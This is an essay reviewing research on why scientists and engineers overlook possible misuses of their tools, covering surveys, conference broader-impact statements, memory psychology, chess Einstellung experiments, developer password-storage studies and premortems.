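Even researchers who wanted to do better didn't know how to begin. None reported using existing brainstorming tools. An assistant professor who felt responsible for the consequences of his work also felt "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". Interviewees wanted guidelines, examples of papers that had handled the subject well, and collaborators from different backgrounds. They found it hard to learn from other people's mistakes because papers often don't record them. Two researchers who discovered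 problems after publication said they couldn't revise their papers without retracting them or adding substantial new work.

Researchers also blamed the pressure to publish. Universities reward papers, and time spent imagining harm delays the next one. A doctoral student said he prioritized technical hurdles, and that unintended consequences were never one of them. A full professor worried that junior faculty did not have "enough oxygen to think about these issues".

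Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, found a similar gap when they surveyed people who work on language technology specifically about misuse in spring 2022. Some 77% of respondents called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The most common answer about preventing misuse, given by 31.8%, was that they did nothing. Another 22.7% mainly tried to choose tasks that they thought would be hard to misuse, without explaining how they could tell. Only 48 of the 256 people who started the questionnaire finished it. Those 48 are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, who may well think about misuse less often and do less to prevent it.

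### When a conference required an answer

Influential machine-learning papers used to include almost no discussion of their effects on society, according to Birhane and colleagues' study of 100 of them. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every author to include a statement of broader impact. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 90% of the papers made some attempt at a statement, and the rest effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". Among theoretical papers, a quarter opted out. The average statement was 169 words long, and positive words outnumbered negative ones.

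Ashurst and colleagues did not count how many statements named misuse, but their word counts give a rough idea. "Malicious" occurs 113 times, so at most 113 statements, or 6%, used it. The share that raised misuse could be higher, because other authors may have written about criminals or abuse instead.

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 of the statements. They identified misuse by malicious actors as a recurring theme but did not count how often it came up. Privacy came up in 19.3% of statements, and effects on the media, such as misinformation, in 6%. Both categories include some misuse, but also other harms and some benefits.

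The statements varied widely in how specific they were. One warned that malicious actors could use the same technology for fake news, impersonation and deceit. Another listed the benefits of its method, then added a warning that would apply equally to any other paper on reinforcement learning, which means training a system by trial and error. It said that any such work "runs the risk of being applied to military activities". Only about a tenth of the statements mentioned when the effects might arrive, and these usually only distinguished immediate effects from later ones. Roughly a quarter indicated who should address the risks.

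Authors had little reason to try harder. The organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement. They also supplied a sentence for authors who foresaw no consequences for society, and some authors used it word for word. In a small survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, the great majority of authors spent less than two hours on their statements, and nearly half spent less than one. A separate ethics review had some effect, but it covered few papers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 papers went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

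The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper in which OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. Few academic groups could assign people to this work, but the statement shows how much more researchers can write when someone has the time.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist on which authors report, among other things, whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society. Other conferences continued to encourage ethics statements. For *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024), Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues collected 1,580 of these statements from language technology papers published in 2022 and 2023. Misuse was among the most frequent concerns, along with bias and privacy. But more than a third of the papers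 identified no ethical issue, and most statements consisted of disclaimers, such as that the authors had followed the field's code of ethics.

Even researchers who study how someone could attack a system don't always write about misuse. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) examined papers on the security of language technology. Most treated dual use or misuse as an afterthought, if they mentioned it at all.

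### Ignorance or incentive

Some of these findings suggest that researchers had not thought of misuse at all. The clearest evidence is that junior biologists said they had never or almost never considered it. The doctoral student's surprise at the Reddit comments is a similar case, though it concerns unintended consequences in general. Other researchers thought of misuse but set it aside. In one NeurIPS statement, researchers argued that their method was "unlikely to facilitate misuse" because it only improved on existing ones. That judgement may be sensible, but they had to think about misuse to make it.

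One researcher whom Do and colleagues interviewed seems to fit both descriptions. He had worked on a computer-vision project that eventually made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. Do and colleagues say that he had not anticipated this, but he said he accepted it because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

Greene and colleagues provide a rough test of the incentive explanation. They asked how much career pressures encourage life scientists to consider each risk or discourage them from doing so, on a scale from one to seven. The averages were 2.85 for accidents, 3.06 for deliberate misuse and 2.89 for the release of information, all on the discouraging side. If careers discourage thinking about accidents at least as much as thinking about misuse, they can't explain why so few people met their own standard on misuse. Training might explain it, since far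 more people had received some on accidents than on misuse. But only 7% had been trained on the release of information, and respondents met their own standard on that about as often as they did on accidents. The groups were small, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

Incentives can also produce ignorance. A researcher who needs another paper by spring has little reason to spend an afternoon thinking about how criminals might use her work. She can later tell an interviewer truthfully that misuse never occurred to her, but part of the explanation is that nobody rewarded her for looking. Merton's account allows for this, because he included lack of time among the causes of ignorance.

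It still seems more likely that the junior biologists simply hadn't thought about misuse. They had little training on it, and most of their labs never or almost never discussed it in meetings. Yet 82% of the participants whom Greene and colleagues asked about deliberate misuse agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it. The computer scientists seem more likely to have had the general idea but left it to somebody else to deal with, since nearly all of them had already seen their own work have unintended consequences, though they may not have thought of any particular misuse.

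A further problem with all these surveys and interviews is that asking people about harm prompts them to think about it. The computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed had received an email about helping researchers to anticipate unintended consequences, so it would have been awkward to reply that the subject was unimportant. Kaffee and colleagues asked people to name harmful uses for each task they worked on, and the answers included fraud, surveillance, censorship and plagiarism. Those answers show what people can think of when asked, which may be much more than they had thought of before.

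A survey can reduce this problem by recording people's own ideas before suggesting any. Karamolegkou and colleagues did this with 200 people, both ordinary users and professionals. They first asked an open question about ethical concerns with language technology, then had participants rate their worry about listed concerns, including misuse, and finally asked for any further concerns. However, they used the answers mainly to compare the public with the professionals, not to measure what the list had added.

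## Why people recognise hazards they did not list

The harmful uses that people named when Kaffee and colleagues asked, such as fraud and surveillance, are well known. People often know about a hazard but don't think of it until something reminds them. Psychologists have found that students choosing a business school and mechanics working out why a car has broken down also overlook things they know, and they explain much of this by the way people search their memories.

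### How one idea leads to the next

People tend to store related ideas together. When they learn a jumbled list of words, they recall it in groups, perhaps the animals first and then the vegetables. In a 2010 paper, Bond and colleagues used this finding to explain why people overlook so many of their own aims. The same explanation can apply to hazards.

Suppose a manager asks an engineer how someone might misuse the company's voice-imitation software. The question reminds her of a fraudster who rang a bank and pretended to be a customer. That makes her think of fake calls from a boss, then from a grandson in trouble. Switching to an unrelated kind of misuse, such as stalking or election hoaxes, would take effort, and nothing prompts her to do it. After a while her ideas come more slowly and start to repeat. She concludes that she has covered the subject, though she has thought only of frauds.

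What people can recall depends on the cues in front of them, which psychologists call cue-dependent recall. If a colleague now says "harassment", the engineer may think of three more misuses within a minute, although she has learned nothing new.

A misuse on a printed list is a better cue still, because the expert only has to judge whether the idea fits, which is quicker than finding it. In *Hypothesis Generation*, Gettys, Manning and colleagues (1980) timed people on puzzles such as naming an animal that fits several clues. Each extra clue took people about 1.8 seconds when they had to think of an answer themselves, but only 0.7 seconds when they were checking someone else's answer. People may also reason better about ideas they don't have to find. According to Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, people often come close to the ideal rules of probability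 when they can see the possible explanations, but make systematic errors when they must produce their own.

People who get stuck may still have more to recall. Bond and colleagues describe a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Endel Tulving in which two groups learned a list of 36 words. One group reread the list after every attempt to recall it. The other had to try three times before each rereading, yet took about as long to learn all the words. People later recalled many of the words they had missed at the first attempt.

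### The aims people left out

In three studies published in 2008, Bond and colleagues used master lists of about 30 items to measure how many of their own aims business students failed to list for choosing a business school or a summer internship. The students omitted 56%, 54% and 54% of their aims in the three studies. They also ranked or rated the aims by importance.

The omitted aims mattered to the students. In the first study, 71% had omitted at least one of the five aims they ranked highest. People may overrate the aims they remember thinking of, so in the second study the researchers waited a week before asking for the rankings. There, 79% had omitted one of their top five, and 35% had omitted the aim they ranked first. In the third study, students rated the omitted aims 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for the aims they had named. They gave only 2.9 to an aim the researchers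 had made up, about mentoring other employees, so they weren't just rating every worthy-sounding aim highly.

More time does not seem to solve the problem. The students in the third study were looking for real internships and had a week to think about their aims. They were reminded halfway through and encouraged to consult other people. Bond and colleagues also doubt that laziness was the cause, because students who listed few aims did not recognise more. That argument is weaker, since a lazy student might hurry through both tasks.

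Senior managers left out even more. In 1995, Keeney began helping the disc-drive maker Seagate set aims for its new software company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise their lists afterwards. The pooled list had 39 aims. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. The managers agreed as a group that the pooled list described what the company wanted, but they did not tick the items individually as the students had, so an executive who never mentioned an aim may not have cared about it.

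For their 2010 paper, Bond and colleagues asked 94 students to list their aims in buying a poster for their room, then showed them 36 possible aims and asked why they had missed so many. Of those who answered, 92% accepted that their lists were incomplete. Of the 78 usable explanations, 49% were about thinking too narrowly and 36% about thinking too shallowly. One student's explanation was "got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things". The question was leading, because it told the students that people are often surprised by how much they miss. People are also not very good at reporting how their own memory works.

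Bond and colleagues then reanalysed the 2008 data to check whether people had thought too narrowly. They divided each master list into four categories and, for each person, ranked the categories by how many aims that person had named in them. In the first study, people named an average of 2.60 aims in their best category, compared with the 1.84 expected if categories made no difference. In their worst category, they named 0.58, compared with an expected 1.36.

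Chance alone could produce a gap about as large as the one Bond and colleagues found, because they picked out the best and worst categories after seeing what people had named. Suppose a student accepts 12 aims, three in each of four categories, and six of the 12 come to mind at random. The six average 1.5 per category, but the student's best category will contain about 2.4 on average and the worst about 0.6.

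An experiment by Gettys and colleagues gives better evidence that people stay close to their starting point. In one puzzle, people had to guess what a place might be from three clues: visitors stayed only a short time, it had unusual smells, and it was open only during business hours. People who were told that a bakery would fit tended to suggest restaurants, fruit stands and flower shops, while those told that a rubbish dump would fit were more likely to suggest chemical plants and public toilets. Across the puzzles, suggesting an answer changed people's guesses little if it was the kind they would have thought of anyway, but a lot if it was a less obvious kind.

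### Why a short list seems complete

People also fail to notice gaps in lists that somebody else has written. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978. College students saw a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches, for a car that will not start. The full tree had six main branches, including the battery, fuel system, ignition and mischief, plus a seventh for all other problems. Two further groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. The researchers asked everyone to imagine 100 delayed trips and estimate how many belonged to each branch.

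Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 of the 100 delays under "all other problems", and 39 under the starting system, ignition and mischief combined. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47 under "other". They put only about twice as many there as the first group had, and divided the rest among the branches they could see. They did this even though the instructions had told them that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", and most drivers have presumably heard of ignition trouble.

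The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, and found them almost as insensitive to the missing branches. However, a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, though they still did not allow fully for what was missing.

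Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to test it against two others, ambiguity and credibility. People may read the remaining branches broadly enough to include some of the missing causes, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have put in everything important. Similarly, a developer who receives an official-looking list of misuse risks, with "other" at the bottom, may wrongly assume that its author has already identified the risks that matter.

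Mechanics also leave out a lot when they list causes themselves. Mehle's *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task* compared expert mechanics with students who said they knew something about cars. Both groups read descriptions of a faulty car and thought aloud about the possible causes. According to Gettys and colleagues, with whom Mehle worked, the mechanics named an average of 3.36 causes per problem and the students 3.43. Together, the participants named 17.8 different causes per problem, so the average person named about 19% of them.

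A good mechanic might name the three most likely causes and leave the unusual ones for later, and Mehle could not tell whether the experts' causes were better than the students'. The Oklahoma group could check the quality of people's answers in another task, guessing a student's major from the courses they had taken, because the university's enrolment records gave the true odds. Someone who named every major with at least a 2% chance would have included the right one 89% of the time. Ordinary students included it 48% of the time, and the university's professional curriculum advisers 51%. So the advisers were missing plausible majors as well as far-fetched ones.

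People in these experiments also thought their lists were much more complete than they were. Gettys and colleagues attribute this to the same failure of memory. People judge how much is missing from a list by trying to think of things that aren't on it, and if nothing comes to mind, they assume that little is missing. In one version of the task, people became less overconfident when the researchers asked them to write down some of the "other" possibilities, or showed them a few.

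This could explain why a team doesn't notice when it has overlooked a misuse. The engineer who can't think of any more frauds doesn't notice that stalking is missing from the list.

### Getting people to add to a list

In a 2010 paper, Bond and colleagues tested several ways to help people list more of their aims. In the first experiment, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 aims for choosing a dissertation topic. When the next page showed them headings such as "personal objectives after graduating", they added an average of 4.5 aims, which they rated nearly as important as their first ones. They then saw the master list and accepted an average of 21.9 aims. Their first attempts had covered 9.6 of these and their second attempts another 2.9, so they had missed about nine even with the headings.

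The headings may not explain the whole gain, because the students also had a second chance to think. The next experiment, with 158 business students, removed the second chance. Students listed their aims in choosing a business school on blank lines, under category headings, or with four sample aims to start them off. The headings increased the average number of aims from 9.2 to 12.7. But students with headings later recognised an average of 7.9 aims they had missed, the same as students with blank lines, so they had apparently just split the same aims into smaller ones.

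The samples seem to have made students miss more aims. Students who saw them missed 10.8 on average and, after the researchers allowed for the four samples, did not list significantly more aims than students given blank lines. Psychologists have found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to remember. The samples included the school's reputation, its ranking and its faculty's reputation, which may have kept students thinking about prestige. Bond and colleagues do not explain how they treated the four samples when counting missed aims, so the true effect may be smaller.

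In the third experiment, 295 business students listed an average of 6.39 aims for an internship and then tried again. One group read only a request to review their lists and add anything they had missed. The other five groups first read a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant aims, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more with little extra effort.

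| Second request | Average number of aims added | Share who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list, no warning | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning, add any more | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, add any more, with four categories | 3.56 | 81.4% |

Most of the gain came from the warning. Asking people whether they have missed anything is nearly useless if they believe they haven't. Once people had read the warning, category names brought no statistically reliable further gain, but higher targets did increase the number of aims they added. No group received a target without the warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking for nine more aims would work as well on its own. Students rated the added aims as highly as the originals, which suggests that they were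 not padding their lists. But Bond and colleagues measured success here by counting new entries, and the second experiment had shown that a longer list can have just as many omissions.

The students who had already chosen an internship did no better than those still looking. This suggests that toolmakers may not learn to list hazards simply by going through the process once.

Asking for a different kind of answer can also help. In the puzzle about the unknown place, Gettys and colleagues asked some people for a place that fitted the clues "for another reason". Those who thought of one were almost entirely unaffected by the bakery or the dump. They then gave fewer of the more obvious answers, possibly because people stop once they feel they have given enough.

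Other people's ideas are also useful, as long as people don't see them too early. When four people guessed a student's major together, their list included the right answer 43% of the time, compared with 34% for one person alone. Four people who worked separately and then pooled their lists would have reached 54%. Bond and colleagues therefore advise people to write their own lists before they look at anyone else's or discuss the subject. Professionals who use checklists could likewise list the hazards they can think of before reading the checklist.

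### Misuses that are in nobody's memory

These experiments concern people's aims and ordinary puzzles, but toolmakers probably search their memories the same way when they think about misuse. They likely leave out many misuses that they would accept at once if they saw them on a list. The figure of roughly half doesn't carry over, because it depends on the list and on the people.

A student is the best authority on what she wants from an internship, so if she ticks "compensates me well", it matters to her, whereas an engineer who ticks "blackmail" may be mistaken about whether her product would help a blackmailer. Bond and colleagues also have no direct evidence that people who overlook their aims make worse decisions.

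A master list can only reveal omissions that its author thought of, and it is also harder to write for misuse than for choosing a business school. Thousands of people choose a business school every year, so Bond and colleagues could ask former business students what had mattered to them. Someone listing the misuses of a new kind of tool may have no previous cases to draw on.

Some misuses are not in anyone's memory, so people have to work them out from what they do remember. Gettys and colleagues studied something similar by testing how well people think of unusual uses for household objects, such as opening a car door with a coat hanger. High scorers also tended to produce more explanations in a puzzle about an unknown area on a map, with a correlation of 0.51 in the better of two studies. General intelligence had little to do with it. The researchers identified two separate skills: noticing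 an object's properties, such as being long, thin and made of metal, and finding uses for those properties. But even people who were good at both produced only 3.6 good explanations per problem, out of at least 26.

Ekins and Urbina may have worked out the misuse of MegaSyn by finding a new use for its ability to predict toxicity.

Misuse also differs from a breakdown because somebody chooses it. A car is no more likely to develop a fault because its mechanic has forgotten it, but a criminal may look for a use that the toolmaker has not guarded against. The misuses that nobody listed may therefore be the ones that appeal to criminals most.

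## How expertise and the task at hand hide other uses

People asked to list unusual uses for a coat hanger know that hanging up a coat is the wrong answer. Toolmakers are seldom asked so clearly to think of other uses. A chemist at work has in mind the one use of her program that her employer pays her for, which may keep her from noticing any other. If so, experts might be worse at spotting misuse than people who know less.

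Psychologists call one version of this problem functional fixedness, which is difficulty seeing that an object could do something other than its usual job. The psychologist Karl Duncker demonstrated it with a puzzle in which people had to fix a candle to a wall using tacks and a box. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle on it. People found this harder when the box was full of tacks than when it was empty, although they presumably all knew that a box can hold something up.

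In the Einstellung effect, a familiar solution stops people from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. Suppose someone has jugs that hold 23, 49 and 3 litres and needs 20 litres. The long method is to fill the 49-litre jug, then pour off enough to fill the 23-litre jug once and the 3-litre jug twice, while the short method is to fill the 23-litre jug and pour off 3 litres. Luchins first gave people five puzzles that they could solve by the same long method. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, report that over 80% of them then missed the short method when either would work. When only the short method would work, 64% failed to solve the puzzle, compared with 5% of people who had not practised the long one.

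Luchins's participants had only just formed their habit, while experts have had years to form theirs. But experts also know more, which might help them escape it.

### Chess players and a familiar checkmate

Bilalić and colleagues tested this on chess players, whose ratings make their skill easy to compare. They showed 34 strong players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. Smothered mate, a well-known sequence, took five moves, while a less familiar sequence took three. Players who missed the three-move win then saw the same position with one piece moved so that smothered mate was impossible. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this altered position.

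| Level | Found the three-move win with smothered mate possible | Found it with smothered mate impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| International Masters | 3 of 6 | all who had missed it |
| Masters | 2 of 11 | all who had missed it |
| Candidate Masters | 0 of 11 | all who had missed it |
| Class A | not tested | 5 of 8 |
| Class B | not tested | 1 of 8 |
| Class C (average players) | not tested | 0 of 8 |

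Every strong player who missed the shorter win found it once smothered mate was impossible, so all of them were capable of finding it. With smothered mate available, Masters did about as well as Class B players did without it, although a Class B player would almost never beat a Master. A second experiment, with four positions more like those in ordinary games, showed a similar loss of skill.

Twelve other strong players who saw both solutions guessed that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one. The true figures were 18% and zero. One of the twelve told the researchers to find a harder problem. Von Csefalvay had also seen the answer first, and may also have overestimated how obvious MegaSyn's misuse was.

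All the players who failed said they had tried to find a shorter solution after finding the first one, and they typically spent eight or nine seconds looking, about as long as the successful players. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same researchers tracked the eyes of a new group of Candidate Masters. These players also said they were searching for a better solution, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for smothered mate. Players who saw only the altered position all found the three-move win, in an average of 37 seconds. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that players who had first seen the original position took 78 seconds, so the familiar idea went on distracting them after it had stopped working.

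These experiments suggest that how someone asks about misuse matters. Asking the players to look for something better did not help most of them, but ruling out the familiar answer helped everyone who had been stuck. If toolmakers are similar, an engineer who is asked "What else could this do?" may go back over the intended use without noticing. The invitation to Ekins and Urbina was more like the altered chess position, because a new medicine could not answer a question about misuse.

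People also let go of a familiar idea more easily when it fails. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* describes a 2013 study of 17 expert and 17 novice chess players by Heather Sheridan and Eyal Reingold. When the familiar sequence of moves was an obvious blunder, all the experts and most of the novices found the alternative. Toolmakers rarely get this help, because a program that designs good medicines gives them no reason to look for another use.

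### Whether more skill makes it worse

Wiley (1998) gives evidence in *Expertise as mental set* that knowledge can be a handicap. Participants saw three words and had to find a fourth that goes with all of them. Given "plate", "broken" and "shot", for example, a baseball fan may think of "home", as in home plate, but the answer is "glass". People who knew more about baseball did worse on puzzles that suggested a wrong answer from the game.

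Bilalić and colleagues object that knowing about baseball does not make anyone an expert at word puzzles, so the baseball study tested people outside their expertise. They make the same objection to a 1995 study in which waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. A better-controlled repeat of the 1995 study found the opposite.

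Within chess, greater skill reduced the effect. The grandmasters noticed smothered mate first, like everyone else, but then found the shorter win in a median of seven seconds. In a third experiment, 12 specialists in one line of play had to reconsider a plan they had just correctly rejected in a similar position. Four of the five grandmasters succeeded, and none of the other seven players did. The researchers also showed the original smothered-mate position to some players below Candidate Master, and all missed the three-move win.

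The experts therefore did no worse than weaker players, but many did much worse than they could have. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the way to avoid inflexibility is "not less expertise but more".

That advice may not help a chemist much. Grandmasters have probably seen the three-move pattern many times, so their extra experience included the answer that other players missed. Another ten years of designing medicines makes a chemist better at designing medicines, but it may not show her how her tools can be misused. For spotting misuse, the equivalent of a grandmaster may be someone who has seen many tools misused.

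Even relevant experience may not come to mind in every setting. In a study that Bilalić and colleagues cite, researchers gave expert bushfire fighters the same problem in different contexts, and all but a senior expert contradicted themselves about where the fire would go.

### Programmers and passwords

Chess players in an experiment know that a better move may exist, but a programmer adding a feature to a website may not be thinking about attackers at all. Several experiments have tested what happens when someone mentions security.

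A website should not store passwords in readable form, because a thief who copied the database could log in as any user. The usual protection is hashing, which turns a password into a string of characters that is very hard to reverse. Good practice also mixes in random characters, called a salt, and uses a deliberately slow hashing method.

Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn up to eight hours to add registration and login to an unfinished social network. Ten students were asked to store the passwords securely. The other ten thought the study was about the usability of programming frameworks, and all of them stored the passwords as plain text. Half of each group had a framework with ready-made code for secure storage, but the students who had not been asked to store passwords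 securely did not use it. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, extended the sample to 40 students.

Fifteen of the 28 students in the full sample who left passwords insecure said they would have protected them for a real employer. So for *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 programmers through Freelancer.com. They randomly chose which programmers to ask for secure storage in the job description. In *Replication* (2020), Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues gave a similar task to freelancers who knew it was a study.

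| Participants | Stored passwords securely with a prompt | Without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers who thought the job was real | 13 of 21 | 4 of 22 |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study | 15 of 22 | 5 of 21 |

The table shows results for the first version submitted by the freelancers who thought the job was real. They did only a little better than the students, so the lack of a real employer seems a poor explanation for the students' results.

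The comparison between these freelancers is not perfectly fair, because they could read the job description before accepting. In the study, 25 of 51 accepted when it asked for secure storage, and 23 of 32 accepted when it did not. Some who refused may have doubted that they could implement it, which would make the prompt look more effective than it was.

When the researchers asked about security, ten of the freelancers said it should have been part of the job description. One wrote, "I cannot find it in requirements, password encryption". Three of the ten had a description that did ask for it. Others blamed the complexity of the program or a lack of time, although there was no deadline. One wanted another €20 to add the protection.

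Thirty freelancers said in a questionnaire that they stored passwords securely even when nobody told them to, but fourteen of them had just submitted a first version that didn't store passwords securely. Scientists may similarly overstate how often they think about misuse when surveys ask them.

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the task with 21 students and 80 freelancers to see whether AI assistants had changed anything. They randomly assigned participants to receive a prompt about security, a request to use an AI tool, both or neither. Many participants used an assistant without being asked, and often neglected security unless someone had asked for it. Among the freelancers, the security prompt still improved the code, and those who received both requests scored higher than people who did not use AI. The student sessions took place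 in 2023, and assistants have improved greatly since. But the ready-made code in the students' framework had not helped people who weren't thinking about security, and an assistant may not either.

### Knowledge people had and knowledge they lacked

In the 2019 study, Naiakshina and colleagues wrote to freelancers who had stored passwords as plain text and asked, "Could you also store it securely?" The replies help show which freelancers already knew how to store passwords securely but had not done so, and which did not know how.

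Of the 22 freelancers without a prompt, 4 protected the passwords from the start, 3 tried to with methods that do not work, and 15 used plain text. After the researchers wrote to those 15, 11 added hashing and 4 added something ineffective. So half of the 22 could protect the passwords but did not do so until someone asked. Another 7, about a third, did not know how. Several of those used Base64, which rewrites text in a different set of characters and which anyone can reverse. "It is very tough to decrypt," one of them said. Including the prompt in the job description did not always work either, as 8 of the 21 freelancers who received it still submitted insecure code.

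Even the 11 look less knowledgeable on closer inspection, because any hashing counted as secure. On a seven-point quality scale, three scored 6 and the other eight scored 1 or 2. One of those eight called the job "a piece of cake" and added an outdated method in ten minutes. Some freelancers had also copied their code from the internet, so the question may have prompted people to look up an answer rather than recall one. Such a prompt is still useful if there is an answer to find.

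In *It's the Psychology Stupid*, Oliveira, Rosenthal and colleagues (2014) found similar gaps when people read code instead of writing it. Their 47 participants, most of them professional developers, each worked through six short programs that contained security flaws. For the first two programs, the researchers asked what the code did and had people modify it. For the next two, they also asked whether the code could give unexpected results. For the last two, they told people that each program had a security flaw and asked them to find it. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 meant pinpointing the flaw, the average score was 0.31 for the first pair, 0.90 for the second and 1.10 for the third.

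Everyone went through these conditions in the same order, so some of the improvement could come from practice or growing suspicion. The low score on the first two programs is also less surprising because the questions about them didn't ask for problems. Still, 25 of the 47 participants knew about a type of flaw but did not connect it with the code they were reading, and 39 said the explicit mention of a flaw changed how they approached the task. One developer said programmers constantly hear that users will make mistakes, but "we do not tend to think of the user as evil". Someone who thinks this way may miss deliberate misuse even when checking carefully for accidental errors.

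Even people who knew there was a flaw to find scored only about half marks on average. Across the conditions, people scored highest (1.27 on average) on a flaw that security specialists had known about for years, in which an attacker slips commands into a database through an ordinary input box. They scored lowest (0.37) on one that had entered public databases of vulnerabilities only in 2013. This is what one would expect if prompts mainly help people retrieve what they already know, although there was just one program for each flaw, so the newer one may have been harder to see. People who recognised more of the types of flaw also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.4.

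### From passwords to molecules

MegaSyn's makers considered misuse when someone asked, much as the 11 freelancers added hashing when someone asked. So a chemist's failure to mention a misuse is weak evidence that she couldn't have thought of it. One sentence in a grant form or project brief might be enough to make her look for one.

Adamala, who trusted the immune system to deal with a mirror cell, was more like the freelancers who relied on Base64 for security, and asking her again would not have helped. A toolmaker who confidently answers a question about misuse may be right or may be relying on a safeguard that doesn't work, and the person asking needs to know enough to tell the difference.

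The password experiments show how often people overlook a known requirement, which may be quite different from how often they fail to imagine a new danger. Security specialists already know that websites must protect passwords, so the researchers' prompt could name both the thing at risk and what the programmer should do about it. An employer can put the same sentence in every job description or in a threat-modelling checklist. The programmer can find working code online, and a colleague can check the result in minutes. Nobody can write such a precise request about a misuse that no one has thought of. The invitation to Ekins and Urbina, for example, named only the general subject.

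Programmers and chemists also have different professional duties. Leaving passwords readable is bad work by programmers' own standards, yet most of these programmers did it. A chemist can meet her profession's expectations by designing a good medicine without considering misuse, so she may be even less likely than a programmer to raise the subject unprompted. If she does think of a misuse, she may have no quick way to prevent it.

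A similar experiment in chemistry or biology would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could ask teams about to release a tool to write its documentation, and also ask a random half of them about misuse. Some questions could be general and others could name a class of harm. Marking the answers would be much harder than checking a database for readable passwords, because someone would have to decide which misuses were plausible. The best answers might also be too dangerous to publish.

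## Premortems

The chess players who had missed the shorter win found it once the familiar one was impossible. In a premortem, a project's leader similarly rules out the familiar answer, that the plan looks fine, by telling the team that the plan has already failed.

The psychologist Gary Klein brought the exercise to a wide audience in a magazine article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). He thought projects often fail because people keep their doubts to themselves while there is still time to change the plan. He wanted the premortem to help people voice those doubts and think of problems that hadn't occurred to them.

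### Klein's procedure

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone independently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including things they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person in turn reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, until the group has recorded them all.
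5. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The details in the briefing can remind people of what might go wrong with the plan. Declaring that the plan has failed is supposed to help them remember too, by giving them something to explain instead of something to predict. The declaration also makes dissent safer. An engineer who objects in a planning meeting is finding fault with her colleagues' work, perhaps in front of the person who sets her pay. In a premortem, she is only answering her boss's question about why the plan failed.

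When people write separately, they aren't distracted by each other's ideas. In a study where people guessed a student's major, those who worked separately and then pooled their lists did better than those who talked from the start. Writing first also gets people's doubts on paper before they hear what the manager thinks. Taking turns mainly makes dissent easier, because the manager has to admit a weakness before anyone junior does and the quiet members get to speak. Revising the plan doesn't help people think of problems or voice them, but the exercise achieves little without it.

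Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina, took up the method soon after Klein's article appeared. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), from EFCOG, a group of contractors that work at US Department of Energy sites, describes the site's more theatrical version. The facilitator tells the team that there are lawsuits, people have lost their jobs, and former colleagues avoid each other's eyes in the street. Everyone then writes in silence for up to 20 minutes, stopping when fewer than a fifth of them are writing at the same time. The whole team works out how to handle each risk, and members can mark the three that worry them most with sticky notes. Involving the whole team seems safer than leaving the list to the project manager, who may have the most to lose from changing the plan.

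Klein's own examples suggest that permission to speak may matter more than memory. One team held a premortem on a plan to give computer algorithms to the military planners of air campaigns. A man who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. It turned out that the developers had already built a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The man may have thought of the problem only during the premortem, but the developers hadn't forgotten their shortcut.

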